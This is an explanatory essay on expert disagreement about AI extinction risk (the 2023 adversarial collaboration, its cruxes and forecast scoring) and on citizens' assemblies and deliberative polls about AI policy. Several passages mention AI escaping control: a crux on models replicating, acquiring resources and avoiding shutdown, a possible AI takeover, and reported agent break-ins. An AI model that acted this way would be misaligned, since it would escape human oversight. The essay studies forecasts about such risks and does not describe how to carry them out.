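The institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. They also recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks the participants debated on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant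 spent 31.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The definition is very strict. The deaths of 99% of today's population would not meet it on their own, because about 80 million people would survive. It also excludes a future in which AI permanently ruled over a large and healthy human population, which some other definitions of existential risk include.

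| Forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics were responsible for little of that change. Three of the six cited how politicians and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after GPT-4's release. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the definition of catastrophe excludes, and so may have been just as worried as before.

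The strict definition does not explain the gap. When the team asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) changed "potential and pitfalls" in the subtitle to "limits" when they published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

### Understanding without agreement

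The team considered four possible explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters that go well beyond AI.

To check the first, the team asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' arguments for their own side included the difficulty of killing everybody, the number of things that would have to go wrong in a short time, and the lack of real-life examples to support the theory. The concerned group attributed nearly the same points to them. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was a hard technical problem, progress was fast, and competition would make developers careless.

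This comes close to the test described earlier, in which each side states the other's view to the other's satisfaction, and the two groups still disagreed afterwards. However, the researchers judged the summaries themselves and never asked participants whether the other group had understood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, and some complained that their opponents had misread them.

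### How much a crux is worth

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely an event was to happen by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux for a concerned person who puts the risk at 25%. The event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. The average is

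0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

Her forecasts after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks that answer is, must average 25%. If she expected the answer to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now. An unlikely event can therefore change her forecast a lot only if its absence changes it a little in the other direction.

The team compared the value of each crux with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* reproduces their results:

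H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

- Before the answer, H(25%) = 0.811.
- After it, the average is 0.20 × H(6.2%) + 0.80 × H(29.7%) = 0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878 = 0.769.
- The crux therefore removes 0.042 of 0.811, or about 5% of her uncertainty.

At least half of the concerned participants had a personal crux that good. The median sceptic's best crux removed about 10% of their uncertainty, but the sceptics had much less uncertainty to remove.

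The most informative question for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds by 2030. The concerned group would have become far less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate. Six questions were uninformative to the median member of both groups, including whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are deployed and whether American economic growth would average 4%.

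### Why the best shared crux closes about 5% of the gap

The best shared crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. This was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The team illustrates the crux with two people under the aliases Blake and Yael.

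| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The team combined the two chances in the first row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is a point (about 5%) less than the current gap. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 1.22 points or 5.35%, presumably because the team measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

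Blake's view would hardly change whatever the testers found. If they found the abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart. The expected agreement comes entirely from the more likely case, in which the testers would find nothing and Yael would become a little less worried.

A forecaster who starts with a very low probability can't expect their estimate to change much. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of their estimate rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Almost anything could also happen in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100.

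The main obstacle, though, is that the groups disagree about what the evidence would mean. In an invented example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely. The real participants had no question that would settle their disagreement this way. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would still put the risk at only 1%, and if they didn't, the median concerned participant would still put it at nearly 23%.

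For the real participants, explosive growth was a poor shared crux. The concerned group expected to learn more from whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070 than from any question about the years to 2030, but learning the answer would, on average, have widened the gap between the groups. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some would take it to show that people can control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close.

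The 5% is not an upper limit on what people could learn by 2030, because nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprising events together, and better cruxes may exist.

### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

The groups agreed more when the team asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives median forecasts of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these harms.

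| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The first three rows don't sum to the last because medians of separate questions need not do so. Both groups gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to deploy such systems widely.

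This makes the dispute look more like one about timing, though nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead. Timing also matters a great deal for policy, because a government can leave most of the work to its successors if it expects the danger in 2450, but not if it expects it in 2045.

### Opposite starting points

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many other species.

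One participant noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. The chance that all five happen is about 3% (0.5⁵), so the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives a 3% chance of survival. People who know equally little about each step can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default.

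### What 22 people can show

The team chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the results provide little evidence about experts with moderate views. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without the debates.

The study's funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, also had a position, having long paid for work on catastrophic risks from AI. It recommended concerned participants and some of the material the sceptics read. Under the study's rules, a panel of the foundation's researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The funder's involvement probably didn't produce the main result, since the sceptics read the material and hardly changed their views.

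The conditional forecasts are the weakest part of the data. The team asked participants twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if two separate events occurred by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The median forecast among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, and 17% when they were asked to spend an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies would barely change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because of the response from politicians and the public.

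### Whose short-term forecasts were better?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

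| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists had also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters had, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists may simply expect their own field to move quickly, which happened to be right for AI. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

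Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk a person saw, so neither sceptics about extinction nor worried forecasters can dismiss the other group as bad at forecasting.

Most questions from the 2023 collaboration run until 2030, but the evidence on some already seems to favour one side. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. The federal framework is still voluntary, which so far fits the sceptics' forecast better. On the METR question about dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 fall short of all three abilities, but they fit the higher figure better.

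The sceptics sometimes had higher expectations of AI than the concerned group. They gave it a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. If that meets the terms of the question, both forecasts were too low, though the sceptics' was closer.

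### Two rival schools write together

Two widely read accounts of AI's future came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses humans at everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. That July, authors from both sides attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown's CSET. The group looked for strong disagreements about the near future and was surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint article, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

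The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in November 2025 and lists 11 points of agreement. It uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| What all the authors accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology | Whether that stops being true somewhat earlier |
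| 2. Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether it will arrive by then |
| 3. AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much high scores say about real work |
| 4. In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not exist | Whether such failures end within about ten years or last much longer |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger quickly follows |
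| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other controls would hold a superhuman AI |
| 7. Today's AI must not control critical systems | Whether a future AI, proven safe, might take on important decisions |
| 8. Developers should have to disclose safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | – |
| 9. Governments need their own technical experts | – |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | – |
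| 11. A secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous | Whether self-improving AI would race ahead or hit practical limits |

The second agreement is partly true by definition, but it is useful because readers know what would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that strong AGI within ten years would mean their view had failed. *AI 2027* is harder to test. The median forecasts behind it for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than at publication.

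The fourth agreement has held up least well. The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, AI did so almost three years before that date with the Erdős result.

The eighth and ninth agreements are the most useful for a legislator because people with very different forecasts support them. They resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is weak. But they are too broad to settle most of the political dispute. Anthropic's leaked bill also provided for independent evaluators, and critics attacked its rules for those evaluators. The article takes no position on a pause, licences for the largest models, or who should have the power to stop a release.

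### RAND's search for shared goals

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, looks for agreement on goals instead of forecasts. It argues that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way for people to live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their own lives. The second is a global security system that keeps rival powers stable enough to build the first.

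The framework could appeal to diplomats partly because it identifies a shared aim that two governments could act on without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Yuan (2026) introduced the paper to Chinese readers in a Fudan University summary of the same title and highlighted its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

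But a goal that more people can accept gives them less guidance on what to do. Jensen Huang, who defends open-weight models, and Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory safety tests, could both say they are protecting human agency. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes the aim of its centre on AGI as moving beyond disagreements over definitions, but no one can tell which policy protects "meaningful agency" without first defining it.

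RAND also runs exercises that could expose such differences. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants respond to an invented AI crisis, guided by a simulated National Security Advisor. Everyone receives the same scenario. If two people accept it but recommend different responses, they probably have different priorities, although they may also expect the same policy to have different effects.

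### What scholars gain from working with opponents

Scholars in other fields report similar results from adversarial collaboration. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration because the two sides had to argue over every choice of method, but serious conflicts were rare. Most also thought the research was of high quality and would do another adversarial collaboration.

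Few experts gave up their original theory. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." The two sides usually learned when each theory holds. One team found that a decision in its own analysis had partly caused the conflict with the other side's model.

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the sample makes the method look better than it is. Tetlock has also promoted adversarial collaboration for years and helped to run the 2023 study of AI risk.

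Most of these scholars could also settle a question with an experiment. Two psychologists who disagree about memory can test volunteers next month, but nobody can run an experiment on extinction by 2100. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined whether language models can help opponents structure a debate and design a decisive test. Such help might reduce the effort involved, but opponents would still have to wait just as long for an answer about 2100.

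### When minds do not change

The 2023 collaboration took its participants roughly a thousand hours and changed hardly anyone's mind. Its clearest achievement was to make two popular explanations for the disagreement harder to maintain, at least about people like the participants. One is that sceptics have never heard the arguments properly, and the other is that worried researchers only talk to one another.

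The list of cruxes can also help funders decide which research to pay for. Tests of whether models can replicate and avoid shutdown would inform both groups, while another forecast of American economic growth up to 2030 would probably not change either group's views. Good news from a panel of alignment researchers would reassure only people who already trusted the panel.

The participants made predictions that anyone can score in 2030. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If testers find none of the dangerous abilities in the METR question, the median sceptic's forecast (1%) will score 0.0001 and the median concerned participant's (25%) will score 0.06. If they find all three, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.56. Scoring several such questions together could show which group understood the 2020s better, but given the tournament's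 results, a better score in 2030 would be weak evidence about 2100.

Opponents may also find that they do not have to agree on the probability. Under the decision rule described earlier, both sides should support a measure if even the lower estimate is above the threshold for action. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity call for the same response, because both are "too damn high". The range from 1% to 25% covers most of the gap between the two groups' medians for that event. This argument would not persuade the sceptic known as Claire, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at one in a billion.

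## Public deliberation on AI policy

A mini-public is a small group of ordinary citizens, chosen partly by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give recommendations. It gives them some of the time and information that experts have when they debate AI. Unlike an opinion poll, it is meant to show what people would think after hearing the arguments. *Citizens' Assemblies* (Wichowsky, 2026) lists AI and affordable housing among the subjects communities have taken up in mini-publics.

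### How a mini-public works

Most mini-publics follow roughly the same steps:

1. The organisers invite people at random, then draw members from those who volunteer, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population.
2. Members receive a briefing, ideally one that people on different sides have checked for balance.
3. They question experts who disagree with one another.
4. They discuss the issue in small groups, usually with a facilitator who makes sure everyone can speak.
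5. They write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The body that asked for advice replies, ideally saying what it will adopt and why it rejects the rest.

In November 2025 an AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. Its members were chosen by lottery, but only from people who had offered to attend, so the selection was not fully random. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people invited, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The organisers drew the 40 members from those 177.

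| | Answered (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighted draw removed the surplus of graduates among the volunteers and reduced the shortage of people on the right. But only 2.5% of the people invited had volunteered, and weighting by education or politics can't correct for whatever made the volunteers willing to spend two weekends on AI.

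### Assemblies, deliberative polls and online tools

Members of a citizens' assembly write its recommendations themselves. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites Irish mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion, and notes that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen now have permanent ones. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI and other digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

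Participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questions before and after their discussions, and the main result is the change in their answers. They don't have to reach agreement. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed the method in the late 1980s, and Democracy Technologies reports that it has been used in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. The organisers usually also survey a control group that does not take part. If support for a law rises by 12 points among participants and by 5 among the controls, the event accounts for about 7 points of the rise. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The control groups had 273 and 67 members.

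Online tools can allow far more people to take part. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) calls this way of selecting statements "bridging-based ranking".

| Statement | Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support |
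|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A simple count ranks statements by total support, while a bridging rule ranks them by their lowest support in any group, so the two can put different statements first. The bridging rule protects minorities, but it also rewards vagueness, since "AI should be safe" would probably beat any statement that defined "safe".

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used a tool of this kind to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the answers. It later added one principle from this research, respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3.

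### Snohomish County's rules for its own AI

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked an assembly of residents how the county government should use AI. According to Barrett and Greene, Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly and offered each participant $500. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 15,000 letters went out and 40 residents began work in May. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, counted 29 participants. If both figures are right, more than a quarter dropped out.

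The residents met for about 40 hours over three weekends. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, they heard from AI specialists, a law professor and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway.

Some participants changed their views. Sanford quotes Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything" and came to see that as impossible. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, had wanted to help the county make the most of AI and began to think about fairness as well. Their views moved closer together, though two people's accounts can't show how the whole group changed.

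Each recommendation needed 80% support to reach the county council. If all 29 people voted, any six could block a proposal. The group passed 35 of more than 50 proposals, including calls for humans to always make the final decision, for staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and for a board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the county's AI. A threshold this high gives the council proposals that almost everyone accepts, but it can hide where people disagree. The participants argued, for instance, over whether the county should be allowed to replace employees with AI. Publishing the vote on every rejected proposal would show officials whether it failed narrowly or had hardly any support.

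The council had agreed in advance to respond, and HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reported that it was expected to explain which proposals it would adopt and why. Councillor Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away. The council received the report on 8 July. Five days later, Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) reported that the council had recognized the work. This recognition does not commit the council to any of the 35 proposals.

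### Meta's forum on AI glasses

In November 2025 Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised a deliberative poll on them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 319 American participants discussed what the glasses should record and who should decide how people use them. An advisory committee checked the briefing, software moderated the small-group video discussions and prompted quiet members to speak, and a panel of experts with competing views answered the groups' questions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

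The last two columns of the table leave out people who answered "don't know".

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Before, without don't knows | After, without don't knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 80.6% | 87.2% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% | 80.4% | 67.2% | 81.8% |
| In public, people decide for themselves | 59.2% | 67.9% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
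| In public, governments decide | 31.6% | 38.9% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| In public, there are no rules | 35.8% | 24.3% | 39.0% | 24.4% |

Much of the apparent rise in support for letting people decide for themselves came from the fall in "don't know" answers. The average ratings for that proposal and for letting governments decide did not change significantly, but there was a real shift against having no rules at all.

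After the event, 67.9% of participants wanted people to decide for themselves in public spaces and 64.5% opposed having no rules there, so at least 32% held both views. Meta could cite the first figure to argue against regulation and a legislator could cite the second to argue for it, although many participants may have meant personal choice within legal limits.

Participants also became more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a good effect on their own lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. It rose by 1 to 12 points in each of the ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, and participants in the Swiss assembly reported a similar change. People may have learned about uses they hadn't known about, or the organisers, who included an AI company and an AI research centre, may have chosen subjects and speakers that made AI look good. A control group can't show which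 explanation is right, because its members receive neither the briefing nor the discussion. To separate the effects of the briefing and the discussion, the organisers would need a third group that only reads the briefing.

That same month, Meta and five other companies took part in a larger forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants accepted agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if users had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) repeats these findings but names no product or policy that any of the companies changed.

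### Polarisation, lasting effects and outsiders' trust

Discussion can drive opposing groups further apart when people talk only with those who already agree with them. In an experiment published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss climate change and other disputed issues in groups drawn from a single city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative.

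Mixed groups with a briefing and a moderator do better. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on policy and disliked each other less. A later study of 21 deliberative polls, which Fishkin also co-wrote, found no routine or strong tendency for small groups to become more extreme. Fishkin has spent decades promoting the method, so independent studies would be more convincing.

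Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, argue that asking whether people moved closer together misses changes in who agrees with whom. Suppose Ann and Ben rate a law 2 out of 10, while Carla and Dan rate it 8. After a discussion, Ben rates it 8 and Carla rates it 2. The average and the spread are the same, so a measure of polarisation would show no change, but Ann now agrees with Carla, a former opponent, and disagrees with Ben, a former ally. If people regroup like this on many issues, they become harder to sort into two hostile camps.

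The best evidence of lasting effects concerns political engagement. A year after the 2019 event, participants still voted differently from the control group, which Fishkin and his colleagues attributed to greater interest in politics. This doesn't show that the participants' opinions on policy lasted.

Evidence about effects on people who did not take part is weaker. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of mini-publics' wider and longer-term effects and judged most of the evidence tentative. In an experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave 3,102 Belgians descriptions of different ways of reaching a decision. Support for the political system was higher when the government adopted a mini-public's advice than when politicians decided alone, but lower when the government rejected the advice. Voters do not always accept an assembly's proposal. In 2018 two-thirds of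 Irish voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had recommended, but in 2007 63% of Ontario voters rejected the electoral system their assembly had designed.

### Who controls the question and the experts

Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, told HeraldNet that the Snohomish participants would "start with a blank page". They could write any recommendation, as long as it answered the council's question. Participant Jessica Rhodes wanted more time on AI's environmental impact and complained to Sanford that the organisers kept steering people back to the council's question. Youngblood replied that the council needed guidance on that question. Both have a point, since the county can easily change how its staff use chatbots, but many Americans are angrier about data centres.

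The organisers of the Swiss assembly let participants choose the issues but selected the speakers themselves. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre that organised the assembly and helped to fund it, gave the main introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. The participants later called for long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient, though they may have wanted that anyway. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but participants can't easily tell which arguments were left out. In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, yet none of the 20 proposals addresses that danger directly.

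Organisers can reduce this problem by letting opponents check the briefing and participants call their own witnesses. Critics of the industry, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, helped vet the materials for the forum on AI agents. Vetting helps with balance, but it doesn't let anyone add questions to the agenda.

### Publicity and unanswered advice

A company can use a forum to look democratic while keeping every decision for itself. In *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, demnext criticizes AI companies for setting the agenda, treating the results as advice and leaving their effect unclear. Companies can fairly answer that the results are public and sometimes unwelcome. For example, only 16% of Meta's participants supported glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record. Public input also led to the disability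 principle in Claude 3, though one principle is a small result. If a company promised beforehand to explain which recommendations it rejected and why, outsiders could judge whether it was listening.

Governments ignore public advice too. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and concludes that officials in all three were not listening and responding to public concerns. Choosing participants by lottery does not guarantee a better response. The members of France's 2019–20 climate convention were chosen this way, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but they later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

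A deadline for a written reply makes it harder for officials to quietly ignore a mini-public, but someone still has to enforce the deadline. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to enduring publics than to temporary assemblies. An assembly of 29 residents disbands when its work is done, while a union or campaign group can return to every council meeting until it gets an answer.

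### What a few days can settle

Members of the public can't become alignment researchers in four days of deliberation. Brigitte Nerlich suggests in *Public engagement with AI* that the most important insights about AI's behaviour may come from mathematics that most people can't follow. More time would not necessarily settle the technical disputes either. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk spent 80 hours on the project, and hardly anyone changed sides.

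Citizens don't need to forecast AI's progress to be useful. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests asking assemblies to set limits for officials before an emergency and to review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The decision rule described earlier suggests a similar division of labour, in which experts estimate how likely a harm is and citizens say how likely it would have to be to justify delaying a useful product, and who should bear the burden. Citizens may also notice things that specialists miss. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke in Snohomish, told Mehr Demokratie that officials usually ask him about purchasing and technical standards, whereas the residents asked what happens to their data when a supplier is sold and whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them.

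Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a more ambitious assembly, representative of humanity and independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would protect the assembly's agenda, but governments might not feel obliged to respond to a body they hadn't commissioned.

### Briefing people or letting them change the question

A one-way briefing is cheaper than a mini-public and works well when people lack a particular fact. Few Britons know, for instance, that AI can help decide who gets welfare benefits, and they could learn this from a leaflet. But handing out leaflets won't help organisers discover that they have asked the wrong question. Organisers who follow the deficit model, and so assume that the public's ignorance is the main problem, have little reason to look for such a mistake.

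In Nextgov's *Experts alone can't handle AI*, three social scientists give the example of a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA with very little public involvement. They think wider participation would probably have put the cost of treatments and access to them on the agenda. They also suggest it might have prevented today's unaffordable gene therapies, which is a stronger claim because many later decisions also affected those prices.

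Suppose officials plan to use AI to assess benefit claims. At a briefing, they explain how accurate the system is and answer questions about it. If participants could redirect the discussion, a claimant might ask why the office needs the system at all, or whether the same money would pay for more caseworkers. Officials would then hear an objection they couldn't answer by citing the system's accuracy. This discussion has to happen before they buy the system, which is earlier than many AI researchers want to involve the public.

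Letting participants change the question also has drawbacks. A deliberative poll measures how opinions change by asking the same questions before and after, which is impossible if participants rewrite them. Participants may also choose a subject that the commissioning body has no power over. The Swiss assembly, which chose its own issues, called for a new federal office and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, but no federal body had promised to reply. In Snohomish, the question was narrower and the council had agreed to answer.

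Organisers could set a main question and reserve a day for a second one that the participants choose by vote. The commissioning body would have to respond to both, even if it responded to the second only by naming the authority that could act on it.
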